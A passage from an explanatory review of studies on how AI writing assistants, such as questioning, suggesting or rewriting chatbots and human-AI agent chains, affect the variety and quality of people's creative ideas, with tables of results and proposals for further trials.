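|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 | 6.11 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 | 4.99 |
| Questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 | 5.71 |
| Suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 | 5.24 |
| Rewriting | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 | 5.03 |

Questions led to significantly more varied ideas than rewriting did, with about two thirds of rewriting's gain in quality. The ideas also seem to have been more varied than those of people working alone. Maier and colleagues didn't plan that comparison, but the difference between the published averages is about 2.7 standard errors.

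The plain chatbot's high diversity is less impressive because its users' ideas were no better than unaided ones, and Maier and colleagues suspect that some of those ideas had strayed from the task. Across the whole experiment, ideas that differed more from the rest of their group tended to get lower ratings.

Maier and colleagues also compared each person's first idea with the refined one. Distance from the average first idea grew by 0.07 with questions, but shrank by 0.03 with suggestions and by 0.09 with rewriting. The finding that questions widen ideas and suggestions narrow them comes from this comparison. The figure for rewriting is probably exaggerated, because the ten-word limit applied only to that group. Its first ideas were much further apart (0.50, against 0.37 in the other two groups), which may be due more to their short length than to their originality.

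The second experiment gave 640 people a more ordinary task, inventing a product for British students that would cost less than £40. This time everyone's first idea had the same 15-word limit. Questions again led to more diverse ideas than one-step rewriting, by 0.39 standard deviations. But suggestions exceeded rewriting by 1.04 standard deviations, so their narrowing effect did not repeat, and ideas from the question group were less varied than those from the plain chatbot.

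The quality results were more stable. Questions and one-step rewriting each improved ideas by about half a standard deviation compared with people working alone, while suggestions and a plain chatbot hardly improved them. Questions were therefore the only method in both experiments that raised quality and also gave more variety than one-step rewriting. These results are not enough to conclude that suggestions are harmful in general.

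### One person in a chain of AI agents

As AI agents take over whole workflows, the question becomes which steps people should still do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each step, with no information about earlier steps except the text it received.

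They first compared all-human chains with all-AI chains. Readers rated the AI stories more creative (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but AI stories written to the same prompt were more alike, with an average distance of 0.19 between them, against 0.53 for human stories. Some of the human variety came from drafts that ignored the prompt. In one chain, the prompt and plan were about an AI becoming conscious, but the draft was about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person reinterpreted the scene as the AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Over two rounds of revision, the diversity of the human stories fell by 0.11.

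Li and colleagues then gave one job in an AI chain to people. The effect depended on which job it was:

| The person's job | Effect on diversity | Effect on rated creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Large increase, which lasted through the later AI steps | Stayed at the AI's level |
| Writing the draft or reviewing | Much smaller than for planning or revising | – |
| Revising | Large increase | Fell |

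The way people and AI edit suggests a reason. When Li and colleagues had a language model classify the changes in the all-human and all-AI chains, people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated what was there. A human plan would therefore survive because the AI builds on it, whereas a person drafting from an AI plan starts after much of the narrowing has happened. A person revising at the end can still change the plot, but may also undo some of the polish that readers like.

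This fits reasonably well with Nguyen and colleagues' study, where variety was highest when people wrote the final text, as the people who revised in the chains did. Planning takes less work, though, and in the chains it kept the AI's advantage in creativity. It does require a real plan, and Li and colleagues made their planners write at least 60 words. The ranking of jobs also needs repeating, preferably with a newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, because each arrangement had only about 24 chains, with six on each prompt.

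### Changing the assistant or changing the work

The table compares the main arrangements. The studies used different tasks and measures, so it can't rank them precisely.

| Change | Diversity restored | Individual gain kept | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots from ten personas | No loss detected, in a small trial | Not measured | None added |
| Mixture of models and personas | 13 to 18% of the human level when the AI finishes the person's work | Varies with the mode and task | Same way of working |
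| Two specialised assistants | Nearly all | About 70% of the gain from one | More people overwhelmed or confused |
| AI polishes the person's idea | All for metaphors, none for explanations | Partly, for native speakers | The person must have the idea |
| AI asks questions | More than one-step rewriting in both trials | Two thirds in one trial, all in the other | Much higher than for rewriting |
| Person plans, AI writes | Large increase over AI alone | Yes | A plan of 60 words or more |

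Changing what the assistant supplies is practical because users needn't do anything. It should also help most with people who accept the first draft, since they contribute the least variety themselves. But evidence for this approach is most limited on the benefit to individual users. Users might also object if the assistant sometimes gave them a worse answer to make ideas more diverse across a population they never see.

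There is better evidence that changing the division of work can raise quality and variety together, but this depends on people's willingness to make an effort. In a sample of conversations from Maier and colleagues, 90% of people in the rewriting group accepted the model's version without developing it further. Rewriting also gave them the best ratings in the first experiment for the least work, so people who are free to choose will often prefer it, which is the social dilemma again. A school or an employer could require everyone to plan first, or a developer could make its assistant ask questions by default, but none of them can easily stop people from using another chatbot.

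The two approaches also overlap. Mixing models and personas helped most where people did the least work themselves, so a varied assistant may be most useful as a safeguard for when people don't want to do that work.

### Models retrained for diversity

None of these six sets of trials gave people a model retrained to be more varied. Nguyen and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that work on rewarding variety during training has studied models without users. DivLM and similar methods make a model's own stories much more varied, but these gains could shrink once people choose among the stories and edit them, as the gains from mixing models did.

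A direct test could randomly assign writers to work alone, with an ordinary assistant, with the same assistant given random personas, or with a version retrained for diversity. All the assistants would need the same interface, and independent readers would need to rate the results. Comparing the last two groups would be most useful to developers, because a retrained model should give different users different answers to the same plain request without a persona.
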